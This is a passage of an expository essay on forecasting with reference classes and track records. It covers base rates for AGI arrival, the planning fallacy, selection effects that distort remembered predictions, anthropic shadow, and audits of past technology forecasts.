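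| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% | Least informative |

The estimates differ most within a single class, ambitious technologies, where the optimistic figure is more than 20 times the lowest. The range is wide because Davidson had to judge how typical his examples were. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and knew that a list of successes would make such projects look easier than they are. So people who agree on a reference class may still disagree widely about the base rate.

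Davidson had the best data for the class he considered least relevant. The research group AI Impacts had studied how long notable mathematical conjectures remained open, and found that about 1 in 170 of the unsolved ones was solved each year. But Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. (That rate also comes from before AI models began helping mathematicians.) For technologies that transform society, he had only two past examples, and possibly neither had as large an effect as AGI would.

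One of the classes served mainly as a check on the method. Researchers were trying to build many technologies in 2020, and Davidson could have made the same calculation for each. If the results implied that several would transform the world within a decade, something would be wrong with the method. Anyone who uses a class to argue that a case is an exception can try the same check by asking how many other cases would qualify for the same reason.

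Davidson also had to decide when to start counting failures. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8.9 percent if the count starts in 1956, when AI research became a field. It is 12 percent if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 3.3 percent if it starts in 1650, when philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. Starting in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives 0.22 percent. Davidson thought this figure misleading, because a year of ancient history involved far less technological progress than a year today. A long record of failure can look impressive mainly because it includes many years when nobody had a serious chance of succeeding.

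He warned that a reasonable person could differ from his first-year estimates by a factor of three or more in either direction. The exercise was still useful because readers could see which judgments produced which numbers.

### Evidence that comparison classes help

People make better forecasts in some areas when they use a reference class, and the evidence is strongest where the past cases closely resemble the new one. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. When predicting their own times, people thought about their plans rather than their past experience, and they explained that experience in ways that made it seem less relevant, in effect claiming that the new task was an exception.

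In a later experiment, the same three psychologists asked some people to describe in detail when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and asked others only for the date they expected to finish. On average, the first group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the second group four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Students who expected to finish an assignment ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished such work. A person's previous attempts at the same kind of task are about as close a reference class as one can imagine.

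The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for large public works. A planner finds out how far similar projects exceeded their budgets, decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raises the estimate to match. In the 258 transport projects that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied, railways cost about 45 percent more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. The projects differ, but they share many causes of delay and expense. A railway planner who used the average for roads would still ask for too little money. Overruns of this size show that the original estimates were poor, but don't by themselves show that the corrected ones are good.

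Political events are a harder test, because many people consider them unique. Between 2010 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of people forecast such events. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, gave randomly chosen forecasters up to an hour of training in probability, which included finding comparison classes and base rates. Their error scores were 6 to 12 percent lower than untrained forecasters' scores, depending on the year. However, the course also taught several other things, and a different course that the project tried in the first year, on exploring scenarios and questioning assumptions, helped just as much.

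In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the principles they had used, and the forecasts marked "comparison classes" were especially accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive", because people are poor judges of how they reached a conclusion. The researchers instead trained a program to recognise comparison classes in the forecasters' written explanations. The program's scores agreed only weakly with the ticked boxes, and predicted accuracy better than the boxes.

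Forecasters who used more comparison classes were more accurate. The correlation was 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project and 0.18 among 485 paid online workers in a later tournament, so comparison classes accounted for about 10 percent and 3 percent of the variation in accuracy. Longer explanations also went with better forecasts, but Karvetski and colleagues found that comparison classes predicted accuracy better. This doesn't prove that using comparison classes made forecasts more accurate, since careful people may both look up base rates and do everything else well. The training also had only a slight effect on how often people used comparison classes once explanation length was taken into account, so much of its benefit probably came from something else.

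These forecasters usually had close comparisons available. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One person wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The second person was using the recent record of the same government with the same type of weapon. Karvetski and colleagues warn that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude class of cases that don't belong together. The tournaments offer much less support for using classes as loose as "predictions of disaster" or "new technologies".

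### Borrowed authority

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people often cite the research on forecasting to support methods other than reference classes. In his post *Taboo "Outside View"*, he recalls that this research once convinced him to recommend the outside view far more widely. He then noticed people using the name for analogies, deference to experts or conventional wisdom, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses still involve a reference class. He describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, since it may rest on very few cases and a looser similarity.

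Kokotajlo isn't against any of these methods, and thinks even a distaste for weird ideas is sometimes useful. But he complains that they acquire a scientific reputation that only reference class forecasting has earned. Someone who says a claim is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, as Davidson did, or may just find the claim odd. Kokotajlo therefore recommends that people permanently stop using the phrase and name their method instead.

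A published reviewer of the post defended the phrase "outside view". The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful, and noted that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" without anyone proposing to abandon those words. The reviewer thought Kokotajlo should have advised people to think about what they mean by "outside view" and to ask others what they mean. Kokotajlo replied that this milder advice was sensible, but stood by his own. They disagreed partly about whether his slogan had improved conversations or made them worse, and both had only personal experience to go on. Another reviewer kept the terms because the methods people call "outside" look for patterns, while those they call "inside" look for mechanisms.

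The reviewers have good reasons to keep the phrase in ordinary conversation. But Kokotajlo's demand is reasonable when someone uses a track record to reject an argument, because the listener needs to know whether there is a list of cases and what is on it. An analogy with one famous failure may suggest what to look for in the new argument, but it doesn't provide a base rate.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for familiar tasks. In *Planning Fallacy*, he tells people whose project is broadly like earlier ones to ask how long those took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own. He writes that the answer will sound "hideously long" and will be true. But he objects to using the same method where the causes differ. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, which Kokotajlo recommends on this subject, he describes a founder whose product he disguises as "snowshoes". The founder expected his company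 to grow no larger than the average company that made "flippers", a related product. Yudkowsky replied that people used the two products for quite different purposes, and asked how many of them would benefit from better snowshoes. The founder thought this sounded like wishful thinking.

Yudkowsky argues that the size of flipper companies was informative only if the same things limited demand for snowshoes. When each side in a dispute insists on its own reference class, which he calls "reference class tennis", they have to look at causes to decide which similarities matter. The founder had a point too, since people can easily invent a causal story that flatters their own plans. Yudkowsky concedes that most people are bad at abandoning a theory when the evidence turns against it, and says he needed about a decade to learn to reliably avoid rationalising. He doesn't report how the company did,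 so the story illustrates his argument but doesn't test it.

### Tests for a fair class

People can often agree on what makes a reference class fair even when they disagree about the new argument. Ideally, they choose the class before they know how its members turned out. When Kahneman asked Fox about teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch, nobody else in the room had heard the figures, so Kahneman could not have picked that class to make the project look bad. Someone who knew Davidson's results in advance could have chosen assumptions that gave anything from 0.2 to 12 percent.

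With famous failures, it is usually too late to choose the class before learning the outcomes. The disputants can instead list every class that a reasonable opponent might propose and work out the base rate for each. If all the rates are low, the choice of class hardly matters. They could also give an outsider descriptions of the past cases with the outcomes removed, and ask which ones resemble the new case.

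The definition of the class must not depend on the outcomes either. If people call a boom a "bubble" only after prices collapse, then every bubble has burst by definition, and that doesn't show how often booms end in a collapse. "Moral panic" has the same defect if it means a public fear that turned out to be groundless, and so may "conspiracy theory" if people reserve it for theories they already reject. A better class would be something like "stock markets that doubled within two years", because anyone could have identified those markets before knowing whether they would collapse, so the share that did is evidence of how often such booms fail.

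The class should also be large enough to give a reasonably precise base rate. One success in 20 independent cases is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent. Laplace's rule gives a single estimate from such a record, or even from three cases, but the estimate is still uncertain. The need for a large class conflicts with Reichenbach's advice to use a narrow one, since each new restriction leaves fewer cases to count. A sensible compromise is to narrow the class only by features that are likely to affect the outcome.

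Most importantly, the new case should be exposed to whatever made the old ones fail. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a proper reference class is one that nobody could divide further in a way that changed the probability of the outcome. As Roth and Tolbert point out, no finite amount of data can show that a class meets this standard, because there are always more ways to divide it. But a reader can at least try the division that an advocate proposes. If the advocate says that a new proof deserves more trust because its author is a professional mathematician, the reader can compare earlier proofs by professionals with those by amateurs. If the professionals did much better, the new proof belongs with theirs. If they failed as often, the author's profession is no reason to trust the new proof more. If no earlier author was a professional, the record can't show whether being one makes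 a difference, so the reader has to find out what was wrong with the amateurs' proofs and whether a professional would have avoided it.

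## Why remembered predictions misstate the record

A well-chosen reference class still gives the wrong base rate if the list of past cases is unrepresentative. People know only the predictions about new technologies that somebody found worth repeating, not all of them or even a random sample. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded, remembered or observed. Most selection effects on old predictions make the record look worse than it was. Some of the most famous wrong predictions also have no known author.

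### Famous predictions that nobody seems to have made

In 2004 the historian Stephen Davies published an article about a "great horse-manure crisis" of 1894. He opened it by complaining that prophets of doom depend on an audience that will not check the record, in a passage reprinted in Kiwiblog's *The great manure crisis of 1894* (2017). Davies wrote that a contributor to *The Times* of London had estimated in 1894 that manure would bury every street in the city nine feet deep within 50 years, and that an international planning conference in New York in 1898 broke up early because nobody there could solve the problem. Motor vehicles then replaced the horses and ended the problem. Davies concluded that people should not let planners control their choices and should reject the precautionary principle, which he described as forbidding any technology until someone proves it absolutely harmless.

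Few of Davies's readers checked it. Access Magazine (2016), a transport publication, gave the *Times* prediction as fact, with 1950 as the date. It also included a similar prediction that manure would reach third-storey windows in New York by 1930. But The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020) reports that no mention of any panic has turned up from before 2004. The New York conference apparently took place, but nobody has produced minutes showing that it gave up. In 2018 *The Times* denied having printed the prediction. The closest item in its pages was a June 1894 complaint about dust and mud. 99% Invisible has added a correction to *The Big Crapple*, its history of manure in New York, acknowledging that some details of the story, which the *New Yorker* and the *Wall Street Journal* also repeated, proved unsubstantiated.

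New York did have a lot of horse manure. By 1880 the city had at least 150,000 horses, each producing about 22 pounds of it a day. A failed search can't prove that nobody wrote the famous sentence, as the Attic of Gallimaufry concedes. But anyone counting a prediction as a failure should first be able to show that somebody made it.

The remark "I think there is a world market for about five computers" has a similar history. People usually attribute it to Thomas Watson, the chairman of IBM, in 1943. Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, passes on IBM's explanation that it grew out of something Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders in April 1953. IBM had taken the plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 organisations that might want it, expecting five orders, and got 18. The forecast was real and too low, but it covered only one sales trip for one expensive machine. Shapiro, who edits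 *The Yale Book of Quotations*, could not find the "world market" wording in print before 1981, although *Der Spiegel* had reported in 1965 that Watson once put American demand at five machines at most. A biography of Watson from the IEEE Computer Society calls the quotation "probably apocryphal".

Even without this quotation, the record doesn't show that the experts of the time forecast well. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, thought one machine might well be enough for the whole country. In 1952 the computer pioneer Howard Aiken recalled that people had originally expected half a dozen large computers to meet every need in the United States. Both remarks are documented, but they are less well known than the famous one, presumably because neither speaker ran IBM.

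The 1981 book in which Shapiro found the quotation was *Facts and Fallacies: A Book of Definitive Mistakes and Misguided Predictions*. A collection like that can't supply a base rate, since its editors had no reason to include predictions that came true. It may not even be a reliable list of failures. University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers* puts the Watson remark first in a list of statements about computing that now sound foolish. The list also includes a 1949 forecast from *Popular Mechanics* that computers, which then weighed up to 30 tons, might one day weigh only 1.5. The magazine was right that computers would become much lighter, and the forecast gets onto such lists because it's funny how much further the improvement went.

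### Exaggerated, open and averted dangers

Some failed predictions were much more modest than the versions people now cite. At a conference in 2024, the investor Sarah Guo played down fears about AI by saying that people had once expected trains, electricity and everything in between to end the world. Some Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. Newspapers spread the alarm, and railway by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. The fear was unfounded, but it concerned the health of passengers, and no credible person seems to have argued that trains could destroy the world.

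The fear of electricity was partly correct. In 1889 a New York lineman, John Feeks, died in public view when a telegraph wire that should have carried a low voltage electrocuted him. Overhead wires had already killed several other people, and New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury the wires. People now retell both the mistaken fear about passengers and the justified fear about wiring as false predictions of the end of the world.

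People also count predictions as failures before the deadline has passed. *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome in 1972, warned that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. That prediction is open until 2072, but critics have already called it a failure, often claiming that the book said gold would run out by 1981. That date comes from a table showing how long the reserves then known would last if consumption kept growing, and the same table gave a much later date for larger reserves. Critics can fairly call the table a poor guide to the supply of gold, but it's too early to call the main prediction wrong, as it is for a warning about AI whose date is years away. Its defenders can't claim it as a success yet either, and a forecaster who always chooses distant dates shouldn't get credit for never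 having been wrong.

The hardest cases to score are warnings that people acted on. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would be unable to tell 2000 from 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that banks, power grids and aircraft would fail at the turn of the millennium. Programmers had been repairing systems for years before most of the public heard of the problem, governments spent billions, and the United States and Russia worked together to make sure that faulty warning systems didn't cause a nuclear launch. Very little went wrong on the day, and the "Y2K bug" became a standard example of a false alarm despite all this work to prevent failures.

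Faults left unrepaired could do harm. In January 2000, a computer at a hospital in Sheffield began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. However, the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. Most likely, the repairs prevented many real failures, some of the money was wasted, and the worst fears would not have come true even without the repairs.

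The sensible warnings about Y2K were that systems would fail if nobody repaired them. The quiet New Year neither confirms nor refutes this for the systems that people repaired. Only the unrepaired systems tested the warnings, and the results were mixed. Someone who counts every averted danger as a false alarm will record warnings that helped prevent harm as failed predictions.

### Successes that come to seem obvious

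In January 1896 the Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera* predicted that cars would transform people's habits and clear the manure from the streets. By the end of the century, according to the Attic of Gallimaufry, many writers expected engines to take over much of the world's transport. These people foresaw the solution that surprised everyone in Davies's story. Almost nobody quotes them, because a prediction that came true now sounds like a plain description of the world, and there is little reason to repeat it.

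Psychologists have measured one cause of this. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to repeat their original estimates or, if they had forgotten them, to give the estimates they would have made at the time. The students then said which of the events they believed had happened.

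For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67 percent when the two questionnaires were about two weeks apart and 84 percent when they were three to six months apart. For events that had not happened, 57 percent of students remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, but a split that close to even could easily be chance.

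The errors could be large. On the trend lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students remembered a 20 percent rating as about 61 percent if they thought the event had happened, and as about 20 percent if they thought it hadn't. As far as the students knew, one in ten of the events they had called impossible had happened. But in their reconstructed forecasts, hardly any event rated below 30 percent had happened, so most of the big surprises were missing.

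This makes people remember their own forecasts as better than they were, and Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that it keeps them from learning how uncertain they ought to be. It probably also makes them ungenerous to other forecasters, although the experiment didn't test that. Someone who believes he saw an event coming will not be impressed by a person who predicted it in print, and will much more easily recall the people who predicted something that never happened.

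### Correcting the count

If we know roughly how strong the selection is, we can correct for it. Suppose people made 100 predictions of some kind and 30 came true. If later generations remember 80 percent of the failures but only 20 percent of the successes, they will know of 56 failures and 6 successes. The success rate will then appear to be about 10 percent instead of 30 percent.

To recover the true rate, divide each number by the share that people remembered. The 6 successes become 6 / 0.2 = 30, and the 56 failures become 56 / 0.8 = 70, which gives 30 out of 100. In terms of odds, the correction is a single multiplication:

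true odds = remembered odds × (share of failures remembered / share of successes remembered)

Here the ratio of successes to failures is 6/56 × 0.8/0.2 = 3/7, a success rate of 30 percent. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two shares, so it works even if people have forgotten nearly everything, as long as we know how much more likely they were to remember a failure than a success. The table shows how the answer changes with that ratio for the same 6 successes and 56 failures.

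| How many times likelier people are to remember a failure | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% |
| 2 times | 18% |
| 4 times | 30% |
| 8 times | 46% |

Correcting the record can greatly change the estimated probability that a new argument is right. If the argument passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 3, that probability is 24 percent using the uncorrected record and 56 percent using the corrected one. A listener who relied on remembered failures would therefore reject a claim that was more likely true than false.

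The ratio is hard to know, and an advocate can't just assume a convenient one. A researcher could estimate it by reading every issue of one old magazine, listing all its predictions, and checking which of them also appear in popular collections. If the collections contained 20 percent of the magazine's failures and 5 percent of its successes, the ratio would be 4. The correction also magnifies the effect of luck. If people had happened to remember three successes instead of six, the same ratio would give a corrected success rate of 18 percent instead of 30.

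The formula corrects only for forgetting, so invented quotations, open predictions and averted dangers have to come off the list first. Suppose the list had contained 14 of these, all counted as failures, so that it showed 6 successes and 70 failures. Applying the ratio of 4 without removing them would give a success rate of about 26 percent, which is still too low.

Selection can also favour the forecaster. In her brochure, a fund manager will mention the crash she predicted correctly and leave out the predicted crashes that never came. If she publicises 80 percent of her successes and 20 percent of her failures, a true success rate of 30 percent will look like 63 percent. A record can understate or overstate a forecaster's accuracy, depending on who compiled it and why.

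### Predictions of extinction

The correction fails for predictions of human extinction. Nobody would survive a correct one to write it down, so the share of successes that people remember is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Every list of extinction predictions that anyone reads will contain only failures, whether the dangers were large or small. Bardi (2018), in *The Impossible Battle against Fake News*, complains that people use the manure story to dismiss warnings of every kind of catastrophe. Bardi belongs to the Club of Rome and is hardly neutral, but for extinction, even a list of genuine failures could not show how large the dangers were.

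The problem extends to natural disasters. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes partly from traces of past ones, but people can only study a past that allowed them to exist. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this name to the part of the possible past that nobody could observe. To see how it works, imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. Over some period half of them suffer a certain kind of disaster, which prevents observers from ever existing in nine cases out of ten. Observers then live on the 500 planets that escaped and on 50 that were hit. Only 50 of these 550 planets, or 9 percent, have such a disaster in their past, although its true frequency was 50 percent. In general, if a disaster has probability P and rules out observers with probability Q, the share of observers who find one in their past is

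P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

When Q is zero, the share equals P and there is no distortion. As Q approaches 1, the share falls towards zero, so the deadliest disasters leave the least evidence. We can avoid this distortion for some dangers. The Moon's craters, for example, give a fairer count of asteroid impacts because nobody's existence depended on the Moon being spared.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner would be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed anything else. Teruji Thomas argued against the shadow in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), and denied that it biases risk estimates the way studying only surviving companies biases estimates of profit. To see how survival can be evidence, suppose there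 are 100 safe planets and 100 dangerous ones, and half of the dangerous ones have been destroyed. Of the 150 that remain, 100 are safe. A survivor who doesn't know which kind she lives on should give hers a two-thirds chance of being safe, up from one half.

The example works because the danger differs from planet to planet. The dispute is harder to settle when the danger comes from a law of physics and is the same everywhere. In a large enough universe, some planets would survive even if the risk were high, and their people would see the same clean record as if it were low. Whether they should treat their survival as evidence of low risk depends on what people can infer from their own existence, and philosophers still disagree about that.

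Tegmark and Bostrom avoided much of this problem when they repaired the collider safety argument in 2005. They used a fact that could have been different even for survivors, the date when the Earth formed. If some natural process often destroyed planets or whole regions of space, fewer and fewer places would remain, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. But the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, later than most habitable planets according to the estimates they used. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

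The argument assumes that people on Earth are typical observers, and it puts an upper limit only on the risk from natural dangers. It applies to colliders because cosmic rays naturally cause similar collisions far more often than colliders do. It doesn't limit the risk from something that only people could make, such as an engineered virus.

A sceptic can still make some use of failed prophecies of doom. If a preacher has named five dates for the end of the world, and each time promised earthquakes in the preceding month, the lack of earthquakes counts against his method, because people would have been alive to see them. Predictions of disasters that kill many people but not everyone leave a record of both successes and failures. Someone deciding how seriously to take a virologist's warning will learn more from past warnings about pandemics than from failed predictions of the end of the world.

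### When an accurate record misleads

Even a complete and accurate record can do harm if people use it too early to decide whom to believe. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang simulated scientists who all try to estimate how often the same coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist flips the coin once and revises her beliefs, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. Her beliefs imply a forecast for the next flip, and everyone can see how accurate everyone else's forecasts have been. In one version, the scientists rate each other but form their beliefs alone. In the other, each blends her own conclusion with the average opinion of the scientists with the best records.

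Across 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the second group was less accurate on average than the first, even though its weaker members could learn from the stronger. It was also much worse at recognising its own experts, since the scientists whom others consulted most were less likely to be the most accurate.

Huang traces this to luck in the early rounds. After a few flips, a good record is mostly luck, but the other scientists already copy whoever has one, so her mistakes spread. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, the scientists' opinions are too similar for the records to distinguish between them. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a scientist who thinks the chance of heads is 70 percent and one who thinks it is 72 percent will score almost the same.

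The group's accuracy improved greatly when the scientists ignored each other's opinions for the first 50 rounds and consulted the best forecasters from then on. It improved only modestly when half of them instead chose whom to consult at random, because those scientists sometimes listened to poor forecasters. Huang doubts that real communities can easily adopt either remedy. Data are often too scarce for a long wait, and no individual scientist has a reason to consult people with bad records for the good of the group.

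The result comes from a simulation, and a different simulation gave a more encouraging one. In a model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, people learn slowly, by trial and error, whom to consult, and the reliable ones end up doing most of the observing while the others listen to them. Huang thinks the slowness protects them, because nobody gains a large following before there is enough evidence of who is reliable. Both models suggest that a short record deserves little trust even when every entry is correct.

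### How to build a fair record

A fair record starts with a source chosen without knowing how its predictions turned out, such as every issue of one newspaper from 1890 to 1900, or every forecast published by a government department. The compiler includes all of the source's predictions, even the dull ones. She copies each one from the original, with its date, its deadline, any conditions and any probability the forecaster gave. If she can't find an original, she leaves the prediction out. This rule alone would have excluded the prediction about nine feet of manure, which has no known original.

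She should also set the scoring rules before she looks up any outcomes. Besides "true" and "false", she needs categories for predictions that are still open and for those whose condition was never met. She should also give credit for stated doubt. A forecaster who gives ten events a 30 percent chance each, and sees three of them happen, has made no mistake, but a careless reader would count seven failures. The Brier score, which Huang uses in a slightly different form, avoids this error. It averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower scores are better. This forecaster scores 0.21, while someone who called all ten events impossible scores 0.30 and someone who called them all certain scores 0.70.

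Grading should be blind as far as possible. A grader who knows that a prediction came from a famous alarmist, or from her own side of the argument, may read a vague sentence more harshly or more kindly than she should, so the compiler removes the names. The outcome is harder to hide, because somebody has to look it up. Researchers who audit old technology forecasts have the same problem, since they usually start long after everyone has learned how things turned out. Asking graders to ignore the outcome is not enough. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* reports that people in Fischhoff's experiments who were told to ignore an outcome couldn't, but thought they had. It is safer to have one person, who doesn't know what happened, turn each prediction into a question with a definite answer, and have another person find the answer.

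A prediction deserves more credit when fewer people expected it to come true. A grader can't judge fairly from memory how unexpected it was, because once an event has happened, it soon seems to have been likely all along. She can instead check what other people were forecasting at the time or what odds bookmakers were offering.

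## What has been measured in technology and financial markets

Researchers have audited some technology forecasts by starting from all the checkable forecasts in a book or archive instead of the ones people remember. In most of these audits, between a third and a half of the forecasts came true, which is more than someone who has read only lists of foolish predictions would expect. Stock market booms and recessions have quite different records, so a person who appeals to "the record" needs to say which record they mean.

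### Technology forecasts checked from a list

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left them wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 percent of the forecasts were counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was 2 or better. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives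 for mining.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50 percent in any other field. Giving every forecast on the list a 45 percent chance would have been much too pessimistic about computers and, on average, too optimistic about everything else. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing, where falling costs let more people use and improve the technology, which lowered costs again. Computing's lead may be partly luck, since one of the nine fields had to come first. But *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, although its data were not enough to explain why.

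It is hard to tell how impressive 45 percent is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation seemed, and some items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were too vague to judge. But Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with about 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but rejects it, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations with odds from 1:5 to 5:1. If odds of 5:1, or about 83 percent, counted as less likely, everything on the main list should have had a higher chance than that. Assigning all 100 forecasts a 90 percent chance, when 45 came true, gives a Brier score of 0.45, while assigning each a 45 percent chance would have given about 0.25 (lower is better).

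Fye and colleagues drew on a wider range of sources. Their study, which began as work for the US Defense Department, used 310 forecasts that analysts could check, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, the kind of technology and its time horizon. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numbers, such as a trend in cost or performance, were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

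The events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened eventually, while numerical methods were better at predicting when an event would happen. An expert's forecast that has missed its date may therefore still come true, just as most of the curriculum teams Seymour Fox remembered eventually finished. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, contrary to the common belief that technology forecasters are always too optimistic about dates.

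In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, one of the same researchers, audited forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Only 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. The rate was 37 percent for technology and 41 percent for population, but 19 percent for the economy (17 of 91). Unlike in the earlier study, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten. The scoring rule may explain part of this, because it lets a 30-year forecast miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three.

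Both studies left out many forecasts that nobody could check. Mullins's team could check 57 percent of its 761 usable forecasts, and often had to interpret even those. For example, a 1964 report predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon. The bazooka dated from 1942, so the analysts assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. That report was the only source of forecasts obtained by polling experts, so its 16 percent success rate may reflect one bad report rather than a weakness of experts in general.

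Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds this comparison unconvincing, even though his employer commissioned the study. A random guess about whether a president will still be in office next year has a 50 percent chance of being right, but there is no such obvious figure for a forecast that a new technology will arrive around 1990. A forecaster can also get a high score by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. A base rate from one of these lists therefore applies best to a new forecast of about the same difficulty, and somebody has to judge how difficult the new forecast is.

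### How the scoring rule changes the record

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a record of people who had not become famous for being right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the firm Arb Research to collect predictions from their nonfiction. The firm found 475 files, covering about a third of that work, and its graders put each prediction into one of three groups: correct, incorrect, and ambiguous or a near miss. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, and its percentages exclude the third group. The final column of the table gives the results with that group counted as failures.

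| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the last group | Success rate counting it as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks the three writers' predictions were specific enough that getting about half right is respectable, and he calls their overall record "fine". Their success rates differed much more on the predictions that graders considered difficult. Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. The graders judged difficulty decades later, when correct predictions may have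 looked easier than they were. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones.

The software engineer Dan Luu applied a much stricter rule to the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He excluded vague statements, including any claim that something "may" happen, and counted near misses as misses. Several futurists had made too few checkable predictions to score. Among the rest, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 percent correct. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent and the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent. Kurzweil's admirers had used the same list of his predictions to credit him with 86 percent.

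Luu objects that Karnofsky "rounds up". He thinks some of the predictions that Arb's graders marked as clearly right were hardly predictions at all, such as a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. But he accepts that even with stricter scoring, the three novelists would do considerably better than the futurists he assessed. Differences in scoring therefore explain only part of the gap between the two audits.

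A set of 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019 shows how much a success rate can depend on the scoring rule alone. Volunteers, many of them readers of the forum LessWrong, rated each prediction from 1 for true to 5 for false. Luu averaged the ratings and found that only three predictions rounded to "true". A reply on LessWrong, *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, reanalysed the ratings and got the same three by averaging, but six if the median rating had to be "true" and 14 if the most common rating did. The success rate therefore ranged from 3 to 13 percent, with the same predictions and nearly the same judges. It was poor under every rule, including Karnofsky's more generous count, in which ratings of false or weakly false outnumbered ratings of true or weakly true by almost three to one.

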